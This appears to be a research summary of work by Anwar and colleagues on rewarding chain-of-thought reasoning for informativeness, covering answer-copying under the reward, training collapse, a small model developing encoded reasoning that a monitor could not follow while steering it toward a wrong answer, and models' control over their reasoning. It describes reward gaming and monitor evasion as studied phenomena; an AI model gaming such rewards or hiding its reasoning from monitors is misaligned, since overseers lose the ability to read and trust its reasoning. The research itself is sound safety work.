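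The obvious way to exploit an information reward is to copy the answer into the reasoning. In the earlier study, Anwar and colleagues deleted all copied passages and found that the monitor's accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. When they told GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of traces stating the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, and the information score rose by about a quarter. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of traces, so they conclude that current models seldom exploit the reward. Still, the increase in copying shows that telling a model about the reward can change how it reasons.

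Setting the reward too high caused a different problem. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the coding task with a high cap, *b*, collapsed into very simple reasoning and often failed to produce any working code, honest or not.

Encoded reasoning is harder to rule out, because the model's own probabilities determine the score and a model can understand its own code. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to solve equations while making a monitor expect a wrong answer. With the information reward added, one of five runs developed reasoning that the monitor couldn't follow, and it had by far the highest information score. That run also failed to solve the equations, which suggests that such a small model can't yet reason well in its own code. In the later work, they added a limit on changes to the outputs, which makes a new code harder to learn but doesn't prevent it.

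Anwar and colleagues also checked whether the repair had given GPT-OSS-120B more control over its reasoning. The original model followed instructions about the form of its reasoning 3.2% of the time, the compressed model 9.1% and the repaired model 9.3%. Short traces are easier to control, and adjusting for length lowers the last two figures to 6.1% and 7.0%. Compression therefore appears to have roughly doubled the model's control, although the adjustment relies on an average from other models. The repair added little, if anything, to that increase and did not reverse it.
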